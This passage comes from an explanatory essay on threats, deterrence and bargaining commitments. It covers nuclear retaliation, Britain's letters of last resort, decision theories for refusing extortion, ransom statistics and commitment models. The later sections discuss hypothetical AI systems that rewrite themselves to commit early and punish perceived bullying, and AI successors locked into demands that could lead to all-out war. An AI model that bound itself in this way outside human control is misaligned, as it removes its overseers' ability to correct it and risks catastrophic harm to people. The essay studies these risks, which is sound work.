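Kavka and Anthony Kenny objected that deterrence must still ultimately rest on a threat to answer an all-out attack with another. Lewis agreed that an all-out reply could only be vengeance and would be wrong. But he thought that nobody under attack could recognise the attack as all-out, so a leader would always have some hope of doing good with a more limited reply. He knew that American war plans included "massive attack options", but didn't think this proved that anyone intended to use them.

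Lewis's argument from ignorance is a good reason to doubt that leaders would face Kavka's dilemma in its pure form, but it doesn't necessarily favour retaliation. A leader who can't tell whether a counterattack would save the country also can't tell whether it would turn a survivable disaster into a worldwide famine.

### People who attacked nobody

Nuclear retaliation would mostly kill people who had no part in the decision to attack, including children and opponents of the government. Lewis himself thought that American vengeance against the Soviet Union would fall mainly on the Soviet government's victims. Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, considers people who accept that waging nuclear war on populations would be wrong but still want to keep the weapons as a deterrent. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, describes Kenny's own position as being that nuclear deterrence is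 wrong because using the weapons is wrong.

Retaliation is difficult to defend as self-defence. Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, distinguishes violence that stops an attack already under way from violence that prevents one by intimidation, and asks whether the second could be a kind of self-defence. Retaliation after a completed attack does neither, unless it discourages a later attacker. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, suggests that a legitimate threat may make it permissible to inflict a harm that would otherwise be forbidden. A homeowner's right to use deadly force, for example, may be an implicit threat to anyone thinking of breaking in. But unlike a burglar, who can avoid the harm by staying out of the house, a child in an enemy city has no way to avoid retaliation.

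The main reply is that threatening people is not the same as killing them. If deterrence works, nobody dies, and the threat has only exposed innocent people to a small risk to prevent a much larger harm. We accept some risks of this kind. Many of us would forgive a driver who speeds to get a dying person to hospital, even though he risks killing a pedestrian.

Kavka used this example himself, but to point out a difference. The driver risks killing somebody by accident, while a defender who forms a sincere intention to retaliate risks killing people on purpose later. Someone who thinks deliberate killing is always wrong may also think it wrong to make oneself willing to do it. The reply is also weak because the people a threat endangers are often not the people it protects. In the illustration, the threat makes the defender's citizens safer by giving the rival's citizens a 2 per cent chance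 of suffering retaliation. The rival's citizens benefit only if an undeterred attack would have led to a war that harmed them too. Even if the reply justifies making the threat, it gives no reason to carry it out.

### Letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister has to answer this question in advance, in identical letters to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander would open it only if an attack had destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to decide instead. It reportedly tells the commander either to retaliate, to hold fire, to use his own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

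Because the letter is secret, an enemy can respond only to its guess about what a prime minister would write. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless can therefore order the commander to hold fire without weakening deterrence, as in the earlier illustration of the perfect bluff. An enemy could work this out too, but it would take an enormous risk by assuming that every prime minister reasoned this way.

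Their public statements don't settle the matter. In 2016, a member of parliament asked Theresa May whether she would authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. She said yes, explaining that Britain's enemies had to know it was prepared to use its weapons. A prime minister who had secretly ordered the submarines to hold fire would have had the same reason to say yes. People have been franker after leaving office. James Callaghan said he would have used the weapons if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, defence secretary in the 1960s, might have had to make the decision if the prime minister had been killed. He later said he would not have retaliated.

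The letters also come closer than Lewis's example to a case in which nothing is left to protect, since a commander opens one only after the British government has gone. Britain's allies might still be fighting, so retaliation could still serve some purpose. But the prime minister has to judge years ahead whether it would, and the commander would have little information from outside. The commander would also have to decide whether to obey, because the letter passes the decision to him without making retaliation automatic, as a machine would.

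### Deterrence without a device

If Gauthier's original view is right, the threatened country can reduce its expected loss from 20 to 3 just by making up its mind. If Parfit is right, a rational country can't do this. It has to change its character first, or hand the decision to something that won't reconsider, such as an automatic system. Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour similarly argued that Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a precommitment guaranteed that the threatener would retaliate.

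Even on Gauthier's view, the rival has to recognise the intention to retaliate. If the country sincerely intends to retaliate but the rival thinks it is bluffing, the chance of attack is still 20 per cent and the loss if attacked is 150. The expected loss is therefore 30, which is worse than making no threat. The intention is worth having only if the rival has more than about a 37 per cent chance of recognising it. An external device can help because a rival may be able to inspect it, whereas no government can detect intentions directly, as the brain scanner in Kavka's thought experiment does.

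The disagreement matters less than it first appears for threats of global catastrophe. Gauthier eventually denied that a rational agent could sincerely make such a threat just by deciding to. An agent that wants to gain from one must therefore bind itself or make itself less rational, unless it can rely on its enemies' doubts about what it would do, as Lewis thought the United States already could.

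## Does a policy of refusing every threat work?

A target can bind itself too. In the opening threat game, if the target had visibly bound itself to refuse, the threatener did best to leave it alone, because the threatener had nothing to gain from a threat and could lose 50. Some researchers, most of them interested in how advanced AI systems will deal with one another, think a rational agent can have this protection without using a bet, an oath or a machine to bind itself. In their view, it only has to be the kind of agent that never gives in to threats, and others have to be able to tell.

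Carrying out a threat hurts the threatener, who therefore has no reason to make one unless the target is expected to give in. An agent that gives in will attract threats that it would avoid by always refusing. If this policy works, it does the agent no harm, because nobody makes the threats it would have to refuse.

Refusal doesn't have to be certain to make a binding threat a bad gamble. In the opening game, a chance above one in six is enough.

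### Refusing without a binding device

*Causal decision theory*, the standard account of rational choice, recommends whichever act will have the best results from now on. Once a bound threatener has made its threat, the best act is to concede, which loses 10 instead of 100. A threatener that understands this will make the threat.

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an alternative called *functional decision theory*. Two identical calculators show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. In the same way, a threatener with an accurate model of the target's reasoning will arrive at the same answer as the target. Under this theory, the target should therefore choose as if it were settling both answers. A threatener who foresees that the target will concede makes the threat, and the target loses 10, whereas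 one who foresees a refusal makes no threat. Refusing is better, so the target refuses, even if someone unexpectedly threatens it.

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives the same advice for a slightly different reason. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Paying gains you nothing once the coin has landed heads, but a policy of paying was worth $450 on average before the toss, so an updateless agent pays. It refuses threats because refusing was the better policy before it learned that anyone would threaten it. This reasoning resembles Gauthier's original view and is open to the same objection from Parfit.

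An agent can adopt a refusal policy without accepting either theory. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) points out that an agent following causal decision theory can commit in advance whenever others will see the commitment and respond to it. A reader objected that such an agent would in effect be following the newer theories. DiGiovanni replied that the two still differ when the other side never sees a commitment. Refusing then leaves the agent worse off and influences nobody, so competition would not obviously favour agents that refuse anyway.

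The newer theories also don't solve the target's problem of convincing the threatener that it would refuse. Agents usually do better by responding to what they learn, and a threatener may doubt that a target facing disaster would ignore its situation.

### When a threat pays

Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent extreme suffering in the future, gives an example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would cost her $500 to press and would destroy all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann judges such threats by three ratios, which the table also gives for the opening threat game.

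| Ratio | Alice and Bob | Opening game | Favours the threatener if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain if the threat works, divided by its loss from carrying it out | 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 | Above 1 |
| Target's loss from conceding, divided by its further loss if it refuses and suffers the harm | 1,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.11 | 10 ÷ 90 = 0.11 | Below 1 |
| Harm to the target, divided by the cost to the threatener | 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 | 100 ÷ 50 = 2 | Above 1 |

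Baumann suspects that extortion works well only if all three ratios favour the threatener. In the opening game the gain-to-loss ratio does not, yet a threatener that bound itself first still succeeded against a target that was free to concede. The ratios are more useful when the threatener is unsure how the target will respond. Alice gains on average if Bob refuses less than two-thirds of the time, whereas the threatener in the opening game gains only if the target refuses less than one-sixth of the time. The ratio of the target's losses is another way to express the critical risk. Bob's critical risk is 10 per cent, so he should concede if he thinks the chance that Alice will press the button is higher than that.

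The ratio of the target's loss to the threatener's is harder to defend. Baumann thinks a threat that would hurt both sides equally probably wouldn't work, but sees no fundamental obstacle to such a threat. Schelling had already argued that a threatener that can commit itself doesn't need to compare the two sides' losses. The comparison also requires a common scale. Alice and Bob can use dollars, but two governments have no agreed unit for comparing their losses from a nuclear war.

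Baumann uses the ratio of a threatener's potential gain to its potential loss to explain why neither superpower in the Cold War demanded money from the other under threat of a nuclear strike. Either could have done enormous harm, but the other would have struck back. If a threatener would gain 10 from a concession and lose 1,000 in the disaster, committing itself to carry out the threat is worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below about 1 per cent. This is a strong argument for refusal when the stakes are existential, because a target with even a small chance of refusing should be able to deter a threatener that would also suffer the disaster.

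A threatener can get round this through brinkmanship, which means threatening only a risk of disaster. If refusal would bring a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the threat is worth making unless the target refuses more than a third of the time. A target therefore has to refuse much more often to deter these threats than to deter threats of certain disaster.

Baumann also suggests ways to make threats less attractive that don't require the target to stand firm. A society can punish extortion, as most already do. People can hold wealth in forms that an extortionist can't use. If Bob's only asset were his doctorate, for example, Alice couldn't gain anything by threatening to erase it. People can also hide what they care about most. But governments have no reliable court to punish extortion between them, and they can't easily hide that they want their populations to survive. Baumann's *Research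 priorities for preventing threats* lists as an open question how far, and in what circumstances, a commitment not to give in can counter extortion.

### What counts as a threat?

Nobody recommends refusing every threat. A country that says it will retaliate if attacked is making a threat, because retaliation would hurt that country too. A neighbour that refused to give in to any threat would ignore this one and attack whenever it would otherwise have wanted to. Defenders of refusal mean that an agent should refuse extortion but respect fair demands and fair penalties, so they need a way to tell these apart.

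One way to tell a threat from a warning is to ask whether the party would do the harmful thing even if doing it couldn't influence anybody. Suppose a company tells its supplier that it will buy elsewhere unless the price falls by 5 per cent. If the company already has a cheaper offer, it is giving what Schelling called a warning, and the supplier should be glad to know. If it has no such offer and would lose money by leaving, it is making a threat. A refusal policy shouldn't apply to warnings, because a company with a cheaper offer will leave whether or not the supplier has such a policy.

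But this test groups some fair demands with extortion. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split 100 and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. A responder who vows to reject any share below 50 is threatening to give up money just to influence the proposal. Most people would still distinguish this responder, who wants an equal share of something new, from Alice, who wants Bob to pay her for leaving him as he was.

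Yudkowsky tried to state the difference in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He proposed that a rational agent should end up with less than its fair share only if the other party also does. If bargaining fails, the agent should end up worse off than it would have been without a deal only if the other party does too. The rule forbids paying a blackmailer, because the blackmailer would gain while the victim lost. It doesn't define a fair share. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition and asked how an agent should act if it had one.

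Governments don't agree on what counts as a threat. In October 1962, the United States saw the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a threat and its own blockade as a justified response. The Soviet Union said that the missiles protected Cuba from an American invasion and that the blockade was the threat. If each government had sworn never to yield to what it considered a threat, neither could have made the concessions that ended the crisis.

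### Threateners who don't respond

Even with an agreed definition, refusal deters only a threatener that finds out what the target will do and then acts in its own interest. DiGiovanni examines the common advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones. Following this advice settles a dispute only if the other party has adopted the same policy or chooses its own policy in response. But the target deliberately chose its policy without responding to the threatener's, because responding would have let the threatener exploit it. The threatener can reason the same way and decide to ignore refusals.

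Baumann suggested that agents able to predict each other perfectly might never have to carry out a threat, because they would make only threats that would work. A reader of *Research priorities for preventing threats* pointed out that a threatener could get around this by committing to threaten every target. Never examining the target's program would make that commitment believable, and the target's policy of refusing would then not prevent the threat.

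One reply is that sufficiently intelligent agents would all see that refusing extortion and demanding a fair share is the best policy. DiGiovanni doubts this because two agents might accept the same decision theory and still model the dispute differently, notice different evidence or have learned from different opponents. They might also have to act before they became intelligent enough to agree. In the comments, a reader suggested that an agent could inspect the other's program, see that it would reject a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that an agent making a high demand would be counting on the other party to inspect its program and ask for less.

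Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* draws a similar conclusion about updateless agents. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has a reason to avoid learning something, because it can respond to the information in whatever way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty remained because the past self still had to decide which information later choices should depend on. An agent that adjusts to what its opponent does can avoid a collision, but it opens itself to exploitation that it would be safe from if it didn't adjust. Soto argued that the right balance depends on what the agent believes about others, and that agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

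Another reader illustrated the problem with Chicken, the game in which each player wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither does. Suppose a program called HawkBot never yields. If you yield to it, your opponents will gain by becoming HawkBots, but if you refuse, you are behaving like HawkBot too, and two HawkBots will crash.

Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve this. A sufficiently intelligent machine can easily beat a human at Go, but it has no such advantage over a copy of itself. Bargaining may be similar, because more intelligent agents will be better at finding both agreements and ways to take a larger share.

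These arguments show that a refusal policy can fail, but not that it usually will. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one, but objects to being confident that they will avoid it.

The worse the disaster would be, the more confident a target must be that refusing will deter threats. Suppose some threateners are *unresponsive*, meaning that they make and carry out the threat whatever the target's policy is. They may have misread the policy, bound themselves without looking at it, or be fanatics. The rest threaten only targets that will concede. A target that always concedes faces every threatener and loses 10 each time, while one that always refuses faces only the unresponsive ones but suffers the disaster each time. If the disaster would mean a loss of 100, refusing is better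 as long as fewer than 10 per cent of threateners are unresponsive. For a loss of 1,000,000, the limit is 0.001 per cent, the same as the critical risk.

This calculation may understate the case for refusal, because a target that concedes once may face further demands. If it would eventually give up 1,000 instead of 10, the limit rises to 0.1 per cent. That is still very strict, because the target can be wrong about no more than one threatener in a thousand. The limit would be stricter if the target also counted the harm to outsiders.

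### Refusing some of the time

In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky also tried to make refusal less dangerous when two parties honestly disagree about what is fair. He suggested that each party list possible deals, starting with the one it considers fair. If that deal gives each side 100, the next might give the list's writer 98 and the other party 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. Each step down leaves the other party worse off, so that party can't profit by pretending to have a more selfish idea of fairness. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists should meet at a deal that is wasteful but much better than none.

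In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful version, in which each party gets what the other considers fair for it. Suppose you think 100 should be split equally and I think I deserve 60. I would get the 50 you think fair for me, and you would get the 40 I think fair for you, wasting only 10. Another reader objected that I would then have no reason to care whether you got 40 or nothing, and a slightly malicious party might choose nothing. Yudkowsky's version discourages this because making the deal worse for you also makes it slightly worse for me.

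DiGiovanni accepts that a procedure like Yudkowsky's prevents conflict if both sides agree to use it, but gives an example in which one side would refuse. An AI called Clippy is bargaining with another called Friendly and is confident that Friendly will back down. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know there is no longer any danger of a fight and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but to check this promise Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

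In a work of fiction, Yudkowsky later described a method that needs no agreement from the other side. The responder in an ultimatum game accepts an unfair proposal with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. Suppose a fair split of 100 is 50/50 and the proposer claims 70. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 50/70, or about 71 per cent, the proposer gets slightly less on average than the 50 it would have got by proposing an equal split.

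| Proposer claims | Responder accepts just under | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% (always accepts) | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | Just under 50 | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | Just under 50 | 21 |
| 80 | 63% | Just under 50 | 13 |
| 90 | 56% | Just under 50 | 6 |

A responder that rejected every unfair proposal would get nothing from a proposer that insisted on 70, whereas this responder gets about 21 on average. It also punishes honest mistakes less often, because it usually accepts a claim that is only slightly too high.

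But when no deal means catastrophe, a responder who accepts 71 per cent of the time faces catastrophe about 29 per cent of the time if the proposer doesn't adjust. Even a small, sincere disagreement is dangerous. If the proposer believes it deserves 55 and the responder thinks the proposer deserves 45, the responder accepts with a probability just under 45/55, and catastrophe follows about 18 per cent of the time.

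These figures assume that the proposer gets nothing if the responder refuses, but loses nothing more. If the proposer would also lose 1,000 in the disaster, the responder can deter a claim of 70 by refusing slightly more than 1.9 per cent of the time, because a 1.9 per cent chance of losing both the deal and 1,000 cancels the 20 that the proposer hoped to gain. If the proposer would lose 1,000,000, refusing about 0.002 per cent of the time is enough. The 29 per cent figure applies to a proposer with nothing to lose, who is also the hardest to deter in other ways.

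The same method works for simple threats. In the opening game, the target can deter a threatener by refusing slightly more than one time in six. Against an unresponsive threatener it then loses about 25 on average, compared with 100 if it always refused. This policy is better than always conceding if fewer than 40 per cent of threateners are unresponsive, whereas the limit for always refusing was 10 per cent. If both sides would lose 1,000 in the disaster, the target needs to refuse only about 1 per cent of the time, and the limit rises to about 50 per cent.

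Graded refusal is therefore a much better policy for the target when the disaster would also destroy the threatener, but it helps little when the threatener would be safe. If the threatener would lose only 10 in the disaster and the target would lose 1,000, the target has to refuse about half the time, and the limit falls to 2 per cent.

The target also has to know roughly how much the threatener would lose, and the threatener has to believe in a chance of refusal as small as 1 per cent. If the threatener thinks the chance is only 0.5 per cent, it will make the threat. The target must then act on the result of the random draw. A leader who drew "refuse" would face certain disaster unless he conceded, and would be strongly tempted to draw again. Unless he was updateless, he would need a binding device after all. Outsiders might also reasonably object to anyone deciding their survival by lottery,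 even at 1 per cent.

### Hostages and ransoms

The best evidence on refusal comes from kidnapping, where some governments pay and others say they never will. In March 1973, Palestinian gunmen seized diplomats in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not pay blackmail, and the gunmen soon killed two Americans and a Belgian. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* describes how these deaths made refusal firm American policy. Kidnappings in Latin America and embassy takeovers later declined, which strengthened the belief that refusal worked. But governments had also destroyed many of the groups responsible, often brutally, and heavily fortified their embassies.

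Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to measure the effect of concessions directly. They divided countries into three groups by how often each gave in, and modelled the number of kidnappings over time, allowing the underlying rate to change at particular dates. They found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more from 1978 to 2013, depending on the group of countries. They also found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

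This supports the claim that giving in attracts more threats, but it isn't conclusive because governments didn't choose at random when to pay. If a country falls into disorder, kidnappers may both seize more people and find it easier to hold out for a ransom, so kidnappings and successful negotiations could rise together even if neither caused the other.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It uses a database of 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The United States and Britain, which refused concessions most strictly, had 225 and 137 hostages, while Italy had 148 and France 143. New America found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken, and thought disorder in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen explained most kidnappings.

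Hostages did much worse if their government refused to pay. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33 per cent of the British and 25 per cent of the Americans. Of the 90 Western hostages whom kidnappers murdered, 41 were American and 14 British. France tried to take a harder line from 2010, and 12 of the 16 deaths of French hostages in the database came after that. Some of those 12 died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for them.

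Neither set of figures isolates the effect of ransom policy. The hostage totals don't adjust for how many people each country had working in dangerous places. Washington's refusal to pay also wasn't the only reason kidnappers treated Americans worse. ISIS released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four Americans died. But it freed most of the Europeans before the United States began bombing it in August 2014, and murdered three of the Americans afterward. Comparing France and Britain is somewhat fairer, because they have similar populations and followed different policies. Similar numbers of their people were kidnapped.

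Both studies could still be right. Suppose kidnappers seize any Westerner they can find, and one hostage in ten comes from a country that refuses to pay, while the rest come from countries that pay. The refusal lowers the average ransom by only a tenth, so kidnapping remains profitable and the refusing country's citizens remain in danger. Ransoms could therefore encourage kidnapping everywhere even though refusing them did little to protect any one country's citizens. The refusing country's own hostages would go unransomed, while every country would benefit from any drop in kidnapping.

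Some kidnappers gain by killing a hostage. ISIS wanted publicity from its beheadings, and by September 2014 more than nine in ten Americans had heard about them. The argument for refusal depends on the threatener losing something by carrying out the threat, so it doesn't apply to a group that wants an audience more than a ransom.

Kidnapping is weak evidence about a single existential threat because kidnappings recur. If refusing one demand causes a loss of 100 but prevents 20 later losses of 10 each, the policy saves 100 overall. A government that loses everything by refusing a demand gets no such later benefit. Kidnappers can also learn from past cases who pays, but there is no record of how governments respond to a credible threat of extinction. However, refusal might deter states better than it deters kidnappers, because a state that starts a nuclear war may lose everything, while a kidnapper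 who kills a hostage may lose only a ransom.

The hostage figures are more directly relevant to whether a well-known policy will influence everyone who might make a threat. The United States has said for decades that it doesn't make concessions to terrorists, yet groups took at least 225 Americans hostage in about 16 years. Some kidnappers may not have known whom they were seizing, and others may not have believed the policy or cared about it.

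## What happens when both sides commit before they know what the other has done?

A refusal policy protects a target only if the threatener learns of it in time. In the opening threat game, when the threatener and the target each committed without seeing the other's commitment, they lost 50 and 100 respectively. Two parties who only want the larger share of something can face the same risk, because each can gain by committing to a high demand, but both lose if both do it. Schelling described this risk informally in the 1950s. Economists later tried to work out when bargainers who understand the risk would still make *incompatible commitments*, meaning binding demands or refusals that can't all be satisfied.

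### Commitments that may not hold

Vincent Crawford published an early formal account in 1982, which Dutta summarises in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011). Two bargainers announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. If both stick to their demands, there is no agreement. Crawford showed that this can happen, and that when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance that the bargainers fail to agree.

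Weak commitments sound safer than strong ones, but they encourage greed by making it less risky. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding that it can't back down. If both ask for 50, each gets 50. If one asks for 60 instead, there is an 81 per cent chance that neither is stuck. Assume that they then split the difference, which gives the greedy party 55. It gets 60 if only it is stuck and 50 if only the other is (a 9 per cent chance of each), and nothing in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. That averages about 54, so it does better by asking for 60. If each had a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck, the average would be about 41, and the greedy party would have done better to ask for 50. The bargainers are in a worse position in Crawford's own model, because neither knows how firmly the other is committed when it decides whether to give way.

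The outcome depends heavily on uncertainty. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that in models where both sides know exactly what they would lose by backing down, bargaining usually ends in agreement, and commitments affect only who gets more.

In the model in Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), trying to commit slightly reduces a party's payoff, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one attempt succeeds, the other party has to take whatever is left. If both succeed, the parties clash. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that when q is below 1, both parties try to commit, so they clash with probability q².

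Suppose attempts to commit work 90 per cent of the time, and one party is trying to commit to taking everything. If the second party makes no attempt, it gets half of the 100 when the first party's attempt fails, which is worth 5 on average. If it also tries, it gets half when both attempts fail (1 per cent of the time) and everything when only the first party's fails (9 per cent), which is worth 9.5. So it tries. The first party reasons the same way, and they clash 81 per cent of the time. If neither had been able to commit, each could have had 50.

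Strangely, the outlook is better if attempts to commit never fail. A party whose opponent is sure to commit then gets nothing whether or not it commits too, so it may as well avoid the small cost of trying. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three possible outcomes in this case. In two of them, one party commits and takes everything without conflict. In the third, conflict is highly likely.

The result for unreliable commitments depends on strong assumptions. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that it holds if the parties can try to commit only before the negotiations begin. The result also assumes that q stays the same however greedy the demand. In practice, a party that would be left with nothing has little reason to back down, so a greedy demand may strengthen the opponent's commitment. Finally, the result assumes that the parties lose only the deal they could have made if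 they clash. If each of them also lost a further 6, the second attempt in the example would no longer be worth making.

Commitments may also wear off. A later model, in Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), lets each commitment lapse at random. The parties begin with incompatible demands and agree as soon as one commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

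In an ordinary negotiation, waiting for one side's commitment to lapse only wastes time, but in a nuclear crisis something could go wrong during the wait. If each commitment has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing in any month, and each month of deadlock carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, about one dispute in 20 ends in disaster. If each commitment has only a 1 per cent chance of lapsing in any month, about one in three does.

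### Two demands for 60

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and each can secretly commit to taking 60. If neither commits, they split the sum equally. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both commit, they clash and each suffers a disastrous loss, L. This is a form of Chicken, since each party wants to commit only if the other doesn't.

If the parties have no way to settle who should yield, game theorists often look at the *mixed equilibrium*, in which each party commits with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between committing and not committing. If the other party commits with probability p, committing is worth 60(1 − p) − Lp on average, and not committing is worth 50(1 − p) + 40p. The two are equal when p = 10/(50 + L).

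| Each party's loss in a clash (L) | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Average for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 50 | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| 950 | 1% | 0.01% | 49.9 |
| 999,950 | 0.001% | One in 10 billion | 49.9999 |

This looks very reassuring. When the loss is already large, making it a thousand times larger makes a clash about a million times rarer. Even outsiders are safer, unless the harm a clash would do to them grows by a factor of more than a million.

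But the equilibrium depends on each party committing at exactly the right rate, and neither has a particular reason to. If the loss is 950 and the other party commits 1 per cent of the time, a party does equally well whether it commits or not. It should always commit if it thinks the chance is 0.9 per cent, and never if it thinks the chance is 1.1 per cent. Suppose each party estimates this chance independently, and half of the estimates are slightly too low. Each party then commits half the time, and they clash 25 per cent of the time instead of 0.01 per cent.

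The mixed equilibrium also gives an odd result when one party has more to lose. Each party must commit at a rate that leaves the other indifferent, so its rate depends on how much the other would lose in a clash. If the first party would lose 50 and the second would lose 950, the first commits 1 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The party with far more to lose would take the gamble ten times as often, which is hard to believe.

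The example also assumes that a party gains only 10 by committing alone. A party that would lose 950 in a clash would give up much more than 10 to avoid it. If the dispute covered enough for a party to gain 500 by committing alone, each party would commit half the time, and they would clash 25 per cent of the time even if both followed the equilibrium exactly. Greater destruction makes clashes rare only if the parties' demands don't grow with it.

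Laboratory bargainers do better than some of these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros, with a proposer making a final offer to a responder. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to reject anything below an amount she chose. Selfish responders should have demanded 10 euros, but most asked for about half. When both people could commit at the same time, their demands clustered even more tightly around an equal split. By the late rounds, almost no money was wasted, whereas people who had no chance to commit still often failed to agree.

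Chlaß and Miettinen think people were returning fair treatment and cared whether both sides had the same opportunities. They also describe a less comforting experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to. An equal split of 12 euros is also easy to identify. The participants had several rounds to learn, which nobody would have in a dispute that could end in a global catastrophe.

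### The race to commit

In all of these examples, the parties choose once, at a fixed moment. If they can choose *when* to commit, each would want to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could push agents into making commitments before they have thought them through. He was mainly worried about AI systems that could rewrite themselves.

His argument concerns "consequentialists", a word he used more narrowly than philosophers usually do, for agents that choose only by the expected results of their actions and don't care how their situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and also cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

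Learning about an opponent first can therefore be a disadvantage. Suppose two such agents, A and B, are dividing 100 as before. If A learns that B has already bound itself to take 60, A's best choice is to accept 40. If A had bound itself to take 60 before learning anything about B, and B had then learned of this, A would have received the 60. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns anything about the other, although it is also most likely to make a mistake then.

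Kokotajlo compares the choice of when to commit to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot of money grows until one of them takes it. Both would gain by waiting, but each gains more by taking the pot one turn before the other would. Similarly, all the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

Which agent commits "first" depends on whose choice responds to whose, not on who acts earlier. Suppose one agent decides on Monday how much to ask for. It predicts that the other agent will bind itself on Friday to take 60, so it asks for only 40. The Friday agent wins because it made up its mind without considering the Monday agent, which lowered its demand in response to the commitment it predicted. An agent can therefore get a worse deal just by thinking carefully about its opponent.

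An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, so the pressure to commit early is also pressure to become updateless early. Kokotajlo writes that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and that he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

### Two definitions of bullying

In Kokotajlo's most worrying example, which doesn't involve greed, two AI systems each think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying differently. One thinks it means demanding more than Nash's solution would give, and the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war.

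The two solutions can differ a lot. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units of a resource. The first can use all 100, but the second has no use for more than 50. With no deal, both get nothing. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule makes their gains proportional to the most each could get, which is 100 for the first and 50 for the second, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33.

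If the first system adopted the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the second adopted Nash's, they would demand 67 and 50. Each would think its own demand was fair and the other's was bullying. Each might have accepted the other's rule if they had talked before committing, since economists have respectable arguments for both. A reader commented on the post that he had seen something similar among people he knew, where groups trying to cooperate on slightly different principles had ended up punishing each other indefinitely.

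The example is made up, and most agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would presumably try something short of war. The example requires both agents to choose a severe punishment, make no exception for honest disagreement, and do this before they know whom they will meet. Kokotajlo thinks the race to commit makes these mistakes more likely, but he doesn't claim that such wars are the default outcome.

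### The delay before anyone can check

A commitment influences an opponent only once the opponent can see it and believe it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, described the problem this causes in an agenda published in April 2026. Suppose two AI systems can each create a successor that will demand 60 per cent of some resource whatever happens. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may create their successors before either can see that the other has too.

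Faster verification makes a clash less likely, but a race to commit first can cancel the benefit. Suppose verification takes one day, and each system commits at a random moment in a 100-day period unless it has already seen the other commit. They clash if they commit within a day of each other, and the chance of this is about 2 per cent. But each has a reason to hurry so that it can commit first. If the period shrinks to 10 days, the chance of a clash rises to 19 per cent, and if it shrinks to two days, the chance rises to 75 per cent. To keep the risk at 2 per cent, they would have to shorten the verification time in the same proportion as the period.

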